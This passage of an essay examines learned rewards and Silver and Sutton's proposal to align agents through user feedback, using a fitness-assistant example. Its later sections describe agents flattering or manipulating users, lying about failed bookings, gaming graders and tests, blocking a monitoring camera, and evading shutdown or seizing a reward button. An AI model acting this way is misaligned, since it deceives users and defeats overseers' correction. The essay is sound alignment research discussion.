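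In the same year, Zheng, Oh and Singh applied the idea to the reward itself in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. Their higher-level learner trained a neural network whose output was added to the task's own reward. This improved performance in most of their tests. However, the network served one agent on one task, and its outer objective was the return from a single *episode*, one run of the task from start to finish.

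Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the method to an agent's whole *lifetime*, which can contain hundreds of episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the researchers drew a new task and a new random policy. The primary agent then trained only on the learned reward, and only the reward carried over to the next lifetime. The higher-level learner changed the reward's parameters in the direction

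$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{life}}_t \; \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \; \nabla_\eta \theta_t \,\right].$$

$G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the task score the agent collects from step $t$ to the end of its lifetime. The middle term is the change in the policy that would make the action $a_t$ more likely, and the last term measures how the reward has affected the policy. When an action leads to a high lifetime score, the higher-level learner changes the reward so that training would have made that action more likely. The formula uses the score only as a number, so the learner doesn't need an equation for how the task produces it.

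The learned reward was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. It could therefore use everything that had happened in the agent's lifetime, including the task rewards the agent had received. Because it depends on this history, the reward is not Markov. Performance was much worse when Zheng and colleagues gave the network only the current step.

One test, Empty Rooms, shows why. The agent has to find an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves before the next lifetime. Early on, the learned reward was high for places the agent had not visited. Once the agent found the goal, the reward led it straight back there in every later episode. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the task's own reward or with a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen places. The standard bonus kept sending agents to explore even after they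 had found the goal.

Curiosity developed, though nobody had programmed it into the reward, because exploring raised the lifetime score. It stopped when further exploring would have lowered that score. Similarly, a fitness assistant might benefit from trying several kinds of exercise in the first weeks and then keeping to the one that suits the user.

In another test, called Key-Box, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. The key and the boxes moved before each episode, which allowed more than 3 billion states. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. The learned reward included credit for picking up the key, although the key was worth nothing in the task score.

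Key-Box resembles the problems reward shaping is meant to handle, since a designer who understood the task could have added a bonus for the key by hand. The learned reward replaces that knowledge with experience from many earlier lifetimes. Unlike potential-based shaping, it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and only the outer objective keeps it aligned with the task.

### Rewards that look too short a distance ahead

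To calculate an exact meta-gradient, the higher-level learner has to trace the reward's effect through every later policy update. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, so the calculation usually stops after a few. The higher-level learner therefore chooses a reward based on what it achieves in those few updates, without accounting for its later effects.

In the exercise example, suppose the higher-level learner measures satisfaction after a single update, and every new assistant starts at 0 hours. Each update takes the assistant halfway to the peak of its reward, so the best reward peaks at 6 hours, which brings the assistant to 3. If the learner waits for two updates, the best peak is 4 hours, and if it waits for ten, the best peak is almost exactly 3. If a developer froze the reward that peaks at 6 hours and kept training the assistant on it, the assistant would end up suggesting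 6 hours a week, twice what the user wants. Continuing to adjust the reward would remove the error, as it did over the ten rounds above.

Short-sightedness can also keep an agent from exploring. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a world called Random ABC, where an agent visits one of three objects in each episode. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws each object's value uniformly at random from a range and then keeps it fixed. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5.

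An agent that always chooses C averages 0.25 per episode. An agent that tries A first gets 0 on average in that episode, so an outer objective that counts only one episode penalises trying A. But if the agent then tries C and keeps to the better of the two, it averages about 0.40 from the third episode on. On average, it is ahead by the fourth episode, and after 100 episodes it has collected about 39 points, compared with 25 for always choosing C.

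The repair was to add a forecast. Zheng and colleagues still stopped the exact calculation after a few policy updates, but trained a second recurrent network, the *lifetime value function*, to predict the score that the agent would collect in the rest of its lifetime:

$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(\tau_{t+n})$$

The rewards $r$ come from the task, and $V(\tau_{t+n})$ is the network's forecast based on the lifetime so far. With this outer objective, the learned reward led agents to visit A and C in the first two episodes and then return to whichever was worth more, while discouraging visits to B throughout. Replacing the lifetime objective with the return from one episode worsened results in Random ABC, Key-Box and a version of Random ABC with changing values.

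The forecast extends the effective horizon without a longer calculation, but it has to be accurate. In a grid world, the network can learn to make it from thousands of complete lifetimes. In the first week, when a new runner is sore and unhappy, the fitness assistant would need to predict how satisfied that runner will be in December.

### Changing tasks and new agents

In the version with changing values, one of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. Agents trained on the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap, while those trained on the task's own reward took longer.

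A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward became negative for the choice that was still best, and the agent's choices became more random. This randomness prepares the agent for the swap because, for a common type of policy, the size of an update after choosing A is proportional to the probability of not choosing it. If the agent chooses A 99.9 percent of the time, a bad result barely changes its policy. At 90 percent, the same result changes it a hundred times as much.

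A fitness assistant could use this to prepare for winter, which makes outdoor running less attractive at about the same time every year. A knee injury can't be predicted this way, but experience with many users might still teach a higher-level learner that plans often need to change, so that it never lets the assistant commit fully to one kind of exercise. In the experiment, though, the task's score included both the old and the new goal and was correct from the moment of the swap, so the higher-level learner only had to help the agent adapt to the change.

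Zheng and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on agents that had not been used to train them. Some agents had reversed controls, so that left meant right and up meant down, some had four extra diagonal moves, and some used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. The learned reward helped all three kinds of agent in Random ABC. It still worked with the changed controls because it depended on where the agent went, not on the action that took it there.

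Zheng and colleagues also trained two methods that carry over a policy instead of a reward. One of them, RL², did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, because its agents could already move around, while agents starting from a random policy had to learn how. But both methods did poorly after the controls were swapped. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a reward captures "what" to do and a policy captures "how" to do it. They do not argue that it is always better to store knowledge in a reward.

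The result with Q-learning is encouraging because Booth and colleagues found that hand-written rewards that suit one learning algorithm often don't suit another. But it covers only one new algorithm in one small world. If it holds more widely, a reward learned with one version of the fitness assistant could be reused to train a later version that can make new suggestions, such as a visit to a physiotherapist.

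Later work in the same line extends beyond learning the reward. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used meta-gradients to learn the rule by which an agent updates its policy and predictions. The learned rule outperformed existing hand-designed rules on the Atari games and also worked well on tasks not used to discover it.

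Silver, one of the paper's authors, discussed work of this kind at a conference in 2024 with Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL. He said that people still design the objective used to evaluate the system's update rules. He called it a proxy objective, and said that improving it makes the whole system work better. People therefore still have to choose what counts as success, even though a learned update rule can replace much of an engineer's work on how an agent learns.

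### Learning which goals people tend to have

In all of these experiments, the task provides the score. Another branch of research builds on inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal that only a person knows. It uses experience with many tasks to try to do this from a few observations.

The basic idea is to learn a *prior*, a probability for each possible goal before the person has acted. Suppose that among earlier users who asked the fitness assistant to make them healthier, 70 percent wanted general fitness, 20 percent wanted to lose weight and 10 percent wanted to train for a race. Suppose also that users who want general fitness choose a hard interval session over a walk 20 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who want to lose weight and 90 percent for those who want to train for a race. The table shows the probability the assistant should assign to each goal after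 watching a new user choose.

| Observed choices | General fitness | Weight loss | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| One walk | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| One interval session | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Two interval sessions | 20% | 23% | 57% |
| Three interval sessions | 6% | 14% | 80% |

If the assistant had started with equal probabilities, one walk would have raised the probability of general fitness only to 53 percent. The prior therefore helps the assistant identify typical users' goals sooner. It slows the assistant down with unusual users, because without it the assistant would have reached 80 percent for the race after two interval sessions instead of three. If no earlier user had wanted to recover from an illness, and the assistant gave that goal a probability of zero, no number of observations would raise it.

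Real goals rarely come in a short list, so Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store the prior in the starting weights of a neural network. Their method, MandRIL, has two levels like the ones above. The lower level starts from shared weights and fits a reward to a few demonstrations of one task. The higher level adjusts the shared weights so that the fitted rewards also explain other demonstrations of the same task. The starting weights act as a prior because fitting takes only a few steps, which keeps the result close to them. MandRIL recovered rewards for new tasks from images, with far fewer demonstrations than a network trained from scratch would need.

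Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, train a helper that acts without waiting for complete demonstrations. Two agents share a reward, but only one of them knows the current task. Over many tasks, the informed agent learns to act in revealing ways, and the helper learns to watch, ask for information and respond to what it sees. A person then replaces the informed agent. In tests, people working with the helper did significantly better than people working alone. The set-up resembles an assistance game, except that the helper learns from practice how to infer the goal instead of explicitly calculating probabilities.

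In both methods, the developer needs training tasks whose true goals are known, or at least demonstrations that reliably express them. The higher-level learner then compares each inference with those goals. In health applications, the developer would have to know what many earlier users wanted, which is the same problem that made the new user's goal hard to specify.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

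Silver described his version of a higher-level learner on a Google DeepMind podcast in April 2025. A person would state what they want, and the system would translate it into a set of numbers that it could optimise on its own. Hannah Fry, the presenter, gave the example of a person asking to be healthier this year, with resting heart rate or body mass index as possible measures.

Silver answered that the combination could change over time. The system might begin with resting heart rate, then add anxiety when the user objected that they cared about that too. Fry pointed out that the surest way to minimise a resting heart rate is to bring it to zero. Silver replied that human feedback at the higher level should catch such errors, because users would report when they began to feel uncomfortable. He applied the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, arguing that a system whose overall goal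 was human well-being would detect the distress it was causing and change what it optimised.

He also said he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes that even the outline of a solution exists.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, outlines a reward function that is a neural network. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or be the result of a Spanish exam for one who wants to learn Spanish. The same network can serve many goals because the user's words determine which measurements count.

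Users also give feedback while the agent is learning, such as how satisfied they are, and the system uses it to fine-tune the network. Silver and Sutton describe the result as a *bi-level* optimisation, with user feedback as the goal at the top level and measurements from the world at the bottom. They present it as one possible approach and do not specify an algorithm.

The fitness assistant's network, for example, might read the request and give heart rate a weight of 0.6 and sleep and steps 0.2 each. Hard evening runs improve heart rate by 1 point and steps by 0.6 but lower sleep by 0.5, for a total reward of 0.62. Morning walks improve heart rate and sleep by 0.5 each and steps by 0.6, for a total of 0.52. The assistant therefore learns to suggest evening runs. A month later, the user reports being fitter but exhausted. The higher-level learner lowers the weight on heart rate to 0.4 and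 raises the weight on sleep to 0.4. Evening runs now earn 0.32 and morning walks still earn 0.52, so the assistant learns to suggest walks instead.

There is a practical reason to let the network read the user's comments as well as their ratings. The word "exhausted" showed which weight to change, and a low rating alone would not have. Comments may also be the only source of information about something like anxiety, which a wristband does not measure and which could not have been included by changing the weights on heart rate, sleep and steps.

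The main attraction is that the system needs little human data. A wristband that takes a reading every minute produces more than 500,000 readings a year, while a user who rates the assistant once a week provides 52 ratings. The primary agent could learn from all the readings, and the ratings would be needed only to correct how the network combines them. Silver and Sutton expect that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning.

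The scheme also avoids human prejudgement, because the user would rate only how things had gone since the assistant began suggesting the evening runs.

A footnote in the paper gives a simpler reading, in which the user's feedback is a single reward that forms the agent's whole objective. The agent maximises it by building an intrinsic reward for itself from heart rate, sleep and other signals. This is the optimal reward problem again, with user satisfaction in place of the task score. Of the two levels, only the user's feedback then represents the goal. The assistant would pursue a lower heart rate only as a means to satisfying the user, much as an animal's taste for sugar is a means to survival.

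### From a known score to a user's feedback

The experiments with learned rewards show that the machinery can work, but they differ from the proposal in what the higher-level learner optimises.

| | Grid-world experiments | Silver and Sutton's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outer objective | The task's own score | The user's feedback |
| When it arrives | Automatically, as the agent acts | When the user responds |
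| Practice available | Many simulated lifetimes | One life per user |
| Changes in the goal | The same swap every 250 episodes | Irregular, with many possible causes |

Mathematically, a developer could replace the lifetime score with a satisfaction rating, because the meta-gradient uses the score only as a number. The difficulty is how many ratings the higher-level learner would need.

Suppose a user rates the assistant from 1 to 10 each week, and the ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose also that a better reward would raise the average rating by half a point. After $n$ weeks on each of two rewards, the standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{2/n}$, so the improvement reaches two standard errors only when $n$ is 128. Comparing the two rewards would therefore take 256 weeks, or almost five years. A meta-gradient estimated from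 the same ratings would be affected by the same noise.

With 256 users, half on each reward, the comparison would take a week. The higher-level learner would then find a reward that suits the average user, but would still have to adapt that reward to each person from a few comments. The learned priors in the previous branch of research would complement the proposal well, because a network trained on many users could start with a reasonable guess about what someone means by "healthier", and the user's feedback would only have to correct that guess.

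The other gap would remain even with more data. In Empty Rooms, reaching the hidden goal is the task by definition, so a reward that raises the score is a better reward. A user's satisfaction is a proxy for health, or for whatever else the user originally wanted. If satisfaction were the outer objective, a rise in it would not prove that the higher-level learner had improved the reward. Zheng and colleagues did not need to consider this because they set out to store knowledge in a reward, not to discover what anyone wanted.

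### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to found the London company Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver wants it to create a superintelligence that never stops learning and works out the basis of all knowledge for itself. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it appointed Junhyuk Oh in September to run its reinforcement learning work. Oh co-authored both papers on learned rewards and the *Nature* paper on learning rules, so the company has the expertise to build a higher-level learner.

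Ineffable Intelligence's public announcements do not explain how its agents will get their rewards. In a 2026 post about the two companies' joint work on computing infrastructure, NVIDIA describes a system that acts, observes, scores and updates in tight loops, but does not say what produces the score. The investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agent will learn with no pre-training and no human data, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They say the company is guided by the idea of an era of experience.

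That plan may leave out part of the 2025 proposal. A reward network can connect "healthier" with heart rate and sleep only if it has learned what the word means, and today's systems learn this from human text. An agent that starts without human text would first have to learn language from experience, or the company would have to add a separate network trained on human data to interpret requests. In a simulated world, the builders could also write the score themselves, as the designers of the grid worlds did. They could then put off working out what a user wants until the agent leaves the simulation.

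## Whether the higher-level learner solves the specification problem

Silver told Hannah Fry that users' complaints would correct a harmful reward, such as one that drives the resting heart rate towards zero. This works if the complaint arrives before any permanent harm and the agent has not interfered with it. Both conditions hold if the agent lowers the user's heart rate slowly through exercise, because a user who feels faint can say so. They may not hold if the agent recommends a large dose of beta blockers.

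### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, published a detailed critique of the proposal in April 2025, titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but argues that no one knows, even in outline, what reward to give them.

Silver and Sutton describe their design in a few sentences, so Byrnes has to guess at the details. He imagines two buttons, one for "good" and one for "bad". A small learning algorithm inside the reward function treats the button presses as its own reward and learns to choose 100 coefficients, one for each measurement, such as body mass index, company profits or Facebook likes. The primary agent then trains on the weighted sum of the measurements.

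Byrnes argues that a very capable agent would do something terrible under any such total. It could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker if steps count, or drug the user if sleep counts. It could also force the user to exercise forever and prevent them from switching the agent off. He calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and sees no benefit in a sophisticated way of choosing among them.

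A footnote in the proposal suggests a simpler reading, in which the user's feedback is the agent's whole objective. Byrnes replies that the agent could then raise its reward by forcing the person to give better feedback, or by changing the person so that they give it. He doubts that the two readings are equivalent. In the two-level version, the primary agent's reward contains only the measurements, so the agent gets no direct reward for satisfying the user.

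An assistant can still gain by influencing the user if it plans past the next change in its reward. In the earlier example, hard evening runs earned the assistant 0.62 a day until the user complained of exhaustion, after which the best it could earn was 0.52, from morning walks. An assistant that foresees the complaint can gain an extra 0.10 a day, or 30 points over 300 days, by preventing it, perhaps by telling the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress.

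Developers currently handle bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but argues that it will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat shutdown and editing as obstacles to plan around. Such an agent might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it. The higher-level learner automates part of the developers' debugging, so it would presumably fail at about the same point.

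Even a correct reward might not be enough. An agent that plans ahead judges a new plan by its value function, a learned forecast of reward, because it has not yet received the reward. If the forecast is wrong, training corrects it only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, and so never receive the reward that would change their minds.

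Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes responded with a thread. In public talks, Sutton has questioned whether AI needs to share human goals. In 2023 he argued that giving advanced agents autonomy may be desirable and even necessary, Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* In 2025 he advocated "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it.

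Byrnes answers the point about cooperation with the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have profited from trade but profited more from conquest. Cooperation between agents with different goals is most plausible when neither side can take what it wants. Such cooperation also poorly describes what the fitness assistant's user wants, which is for the assistant to pursue their health. Someone must still work out how to specify that goal, even if Sutton is right about AI in general.

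### Which premises need a more capable agent

Byrnes's argument combines several claims, and some of them already apply to ordinary software.

| Claim | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Measurements can improve while health does not | Advice that affects a flawed measurement |
| The agent can raise the user's ratings by influencing them | Conversation with the user |
| The agent can keep the user from changing its reward | Plans that extend past the change, and a way to affect it |
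| Every possible weighting leads to severe harm | Strong planning and many ways to act in the world |
| Debugging stops working | The ability to anticipate checks and evade them |

An assistant that can only send one message a day can't take anyone's wristband. It might recommend bumpy bus rides, which is bad, but the designer can correct it. The claim that every weighting leads to severe harm therefore depends heavily on what the agent can do. Byrnes supports the claim with examples and an invitation to propose a reward he can't break, but he doesn't prove it.

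Restricting the assistant to messages would answer much of the objection, but it would abandon part of the proposal. Silver and Sutton want agents that act autonomously over years and discover strategies that might never occur to a human. Their examples include operating a telescope and controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Byrnes also assumes that these agents will lack the social instincts that restrain most people. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to want to queue. Similarly, it could learn exactly what its user wants without caring about it. Language models are different because they learn to reproduce human text, including how people behave towards each other. Byrnes accepts that their apparent kindness is some evidence that they are safe, but expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning contributes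 more to their abilities.

A fitness assistant built today would almost certainly start from a language model, so the comparison with a callous stranger is too harsh for now. The tests on OpenAI's o3 partly support the prediction, since later checkpoints in one reinforcement learning run increasingly favored their grader over users.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects specification failures to return as a serious problem because reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". This premise, too, has already become weaker, because it is not true of a rubric graded by a language model. A commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) observes that rewards for language models now draw on written specifications or on Anthropic's constitution for its models, as interpreted by another model.

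Natural language doesn't remove the difficulty, though. In the same essay, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. The two are the same in practice because a grader can penalise only the lies it detects. A fitness rubric that forbids misleading the user has the same weakness.

### Whether flawed rewards would limit capability

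A commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested that the most dangerous part of his scenario might never arise if reward hacking stopped agents from becoming very capable. AlphaZero could become superhuman because it had no way to cheat at Go. But if a company trained a million AI researchers on a reward that favoured convincing papers, they might learn to write papers that looked good but contained nothing that worked, and progress would stall until someone fixed the reward. Solving that problem might also provide the tools needed to align the agents.

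Byrnes replied that people can avoid much of this by waiting for results. In his example, someone gives an agent $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They then wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. Nobody has to understand the agent's business plan, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

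Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) examines this scheme in more detail. He expects that a few presses would make a suitably designed agent want more, much as an addictive drug would, and that the agent would then work hard for whoever controlled the button. The scheme fails when the agent becomes able to seize the button or manipulate the person pressing it. Byrnes calls it a terrible plan, but thinks it could make a lot of money before it fails. Developers could therefore have the money and the incentive to keep building more capable agents without solving the alignment problem.

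The scheme works less well when results are hard to judge. Alignment researchers disagree about which plans would work, so an agent rewarded for convincing them could succeed with a plan that wouldn't work. The commenter objected that human grading would also lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes said that a person needs to check only the final result. They agreed that a lot depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it.

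Events since then count against the idea that reward hacking must be solved first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were highly capable, yet they spent days trying to make a scorer accept a cheat. Byrnes's short-term forecast was also too optimistic. In the same exchange, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would correct very soon without new ideas, but more than a year later METR still found deceptive or overreaching actions to be routine on hard tasks.

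### Training on users' approval

A model needs much less capability to influence its user than to seize a button, and there is already evidence that training on approval can teach it to do so. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

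In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. The newsletter *May 2025 News* (2025) describes this as a case where RLHF "backfires in a way your tests miss".

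Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It partly supports Silver, since people's complaints led to a correction within days. But public criticism and OpenAI's own review prompted that correction. The ratings, which are closest to the signal a higher-level learner would use, had favoured the update.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and travel bookings. Some models learned to encourage harmful habits or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

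The small percentage of susceptible users offers little protection. Suppose that telling users to skip exercise raises the ratings of the susceptible 2 percent by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 1. Giving this advice to all users changes the average rating by $0.02 \times 3 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.92$, so training discourages it. Giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06, so training encourages it. A model therefore behaves worse if it can tell the two groups apart. A designer would also find a 0.06-point increase very hard to notice.

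Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out manipulative examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't measure how often real people would reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn to manipulate its raters without being able to plan a takeover.

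### Replacing a reward before it does damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) provides the best theoretical support for changing a reward during use. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The agent keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its reward, and because resources are limited, it eventually has to sacrifice some attributes to improve others.

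Such an agent takes resources from the omitted attributes for as long as those resources can raise its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this makes the person's overall utility fall without limit. Roughly, the harm from neglecting some attributes has to outweigh the gains from improving the others.

Suppose the fitness assistant's user has 12 free hours a week to divide among exercise $e$, extra sleep $s$ and time with friends $f$. Their wellbeing is $\ln e + \ln s + \ln f$, so the first hours spent on each matter most. The wristband can't measure friendship, so the reward is only $\ln e + \ln s$.

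| Exercise | Extra sleep | Friends | Reward | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 hours | 5.9 hours | 0.2 hours | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The assistant helps at first because the user began with little exercise or extra sleep. After the balanced week in the second row, the reward keeps rising while wellbeing falls, and wellbeing falls without limit as time with friends approaches zero.

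Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can prevent this by updating the proxy reward as the agent works. Suppose the assistant starts from the balanced week and takes another half hour from friends each week. If the user adds friends to the reward after one week, wellbeing has fallen only from 4.16 to 4.15. After seven weeks it has fallen to 2.81, and after eight the user has no time left for friends. The new reward may leave out sleep instead and need changing again, but frequent updates can keep all three near four hours.

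This result exposes a gap in the snake-pit argument. Even if Byrnes is right that every available reward is bad when fully maximised, choosing among them can still be useful. In the example, any reward that covers only two of the three activities is disastrous if the assistant pursues it forever, but switching between these rewards works well. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room comfortable by switching a heater on and off, though the room would be uncomfortable if the heater were always on or always off.

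The repair works only if the harm is reversible, the user notices which attribute is getting worse, and feedback keeps pace with the agent. A user may be able to make up lost hours with friends, but a damaged knee may be permanent. If the assistant could move four hours a week instead of half an hour, a user who gave feedback once a week would always be too late. A more capable agent may therefore need more frequent supervision, even if it has no incentive to avoid it.

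Finally, the agent in the model pursues its current reward and does nothing to prevent the next update, whereas Byrnes's argument is about agents that do try to prevent it. The theorem therefore supports Silver and Sutton's proposal for an assistant with modest abilities and reversible effects, but does not address Byrnes's objection to a far more capable one.

### How much feedback one user can give

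Updates also have to contain enough information. If the user presses "good" or "bad" once a day and never makes a mistake, each press provides at most one *bit*, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A year of presses provides at most 365 bits, or 3.65 bits for each of Byrnes's 100 weights if shared equally, which is enough to distinguish about 12 values per weight.

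Real answers would provide less. The limit of one bit applies only if the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand. If the user presses "good" on 90 percent of days, whatever the reward, an answer provides on average no more than

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The yearly total then falls to about 171 bits, or 1.7 per weight, which is enough to distinguish only about three values. Mistakes and changing moods reduce it further. Following Byrnes's advice to wait for results also lowers the total, because a user who answers only after each quarterly fitness test provides at most four bits a year.

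Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the information needed. If the learner knows that only five of the 100 measurements matter to any one user, identifying those five among about 75 million possible sets takes about 26 bits. Setting each of the five weights to 4 bits of precision takes another 20. Collecting all 46 bits would take about six weeks of ideal daily answers instead of more than a year.

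A language model could do better, because its training text includes a great deal about what people mean by "healthier". If it can narrow the possibilities to 1,000 plausible reward functions, the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify one of them, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The user's comments would help too, because "my knee hurts" gives the model more information than a press of "bad". Silver's claim that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning is therefore plausible if the system starts with such a model.

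As with any prior, the shortcut fails if the right reward is not among the 1,000, as could be the case for a user recovering from an eating disorder. The knowledge also has to be part of the reward. If it is only in the primary agent's policy, the agent may use it to predict what will please the user but have no reason to protect their health.

Even with plenty of information, a learner can learn only about situations the feedback covers. The user may never have commented on bus rides or moving the wristband, because neither had come up. A language model could guess the user's view of such a trick, but the higher-level learner would have to query it before the primary agent used the trick.

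### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

In the example of the exhausted runner, the assistant had a reason to discourage complaints because its return included rewards from the following months. A designer could remove this incentive by not rewarding the assistant for later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

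Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole return that follows it. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward $r_t$ and an overseer's approval $A$:

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer understands why it is worthwhile. It gains nothing from a step whose only benefit is to make a later reward easier to exploit.

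In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because it did not reward the model for writing tests that its code would later pass. In another experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera was there to detect extra boxes. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and push more than one into the hole, but the MONA agent did not.

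The fitness assistant might choose between three plans, none of which earns an immediate reward. The coach's approval is a forecast of the later reward.

| Plan | Later reward | Coach's approval | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the wristband to the hand the user gestures with | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a standard running plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow an unusual plan of short, intense sessions | 9 | 3 | 9 |

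Ordinary training cannot distinguish the trick from the unusual plan, because both earn 9. MONA rules out the trick by selecting the standard running plan, but the user loses 3 points of real benefit because the coach doesn't recognize that the unusual plan is better.

This brings back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. Byrnes notes that they use strikingly similar language to the MONA team when describing strategies that people don't understand, though they present these strategies as an aim and the MONA team presents them as a danger. He thinks MONA is too limiting and that artificial general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, but he regards this as bad news.

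MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that increase the reward within a single step. If users rate each message as soon as they read it, the assistant can still get a higher rating by flattering them, as GPT-4o may have done. The designer would have to make the immediate reward harder to influence or rely on the coach to disapprove of flattery.

For fitness advice, the loss may be acceptable, since a standard plan already helps most people and a bad one can injure them. The coach can also test the unusual plan with a few willing users and approve it for others if it works. New strategies would then spread only as fast as coaches could test them. That delay would be a much greater loss for an agent meant to make scientific discoveries.
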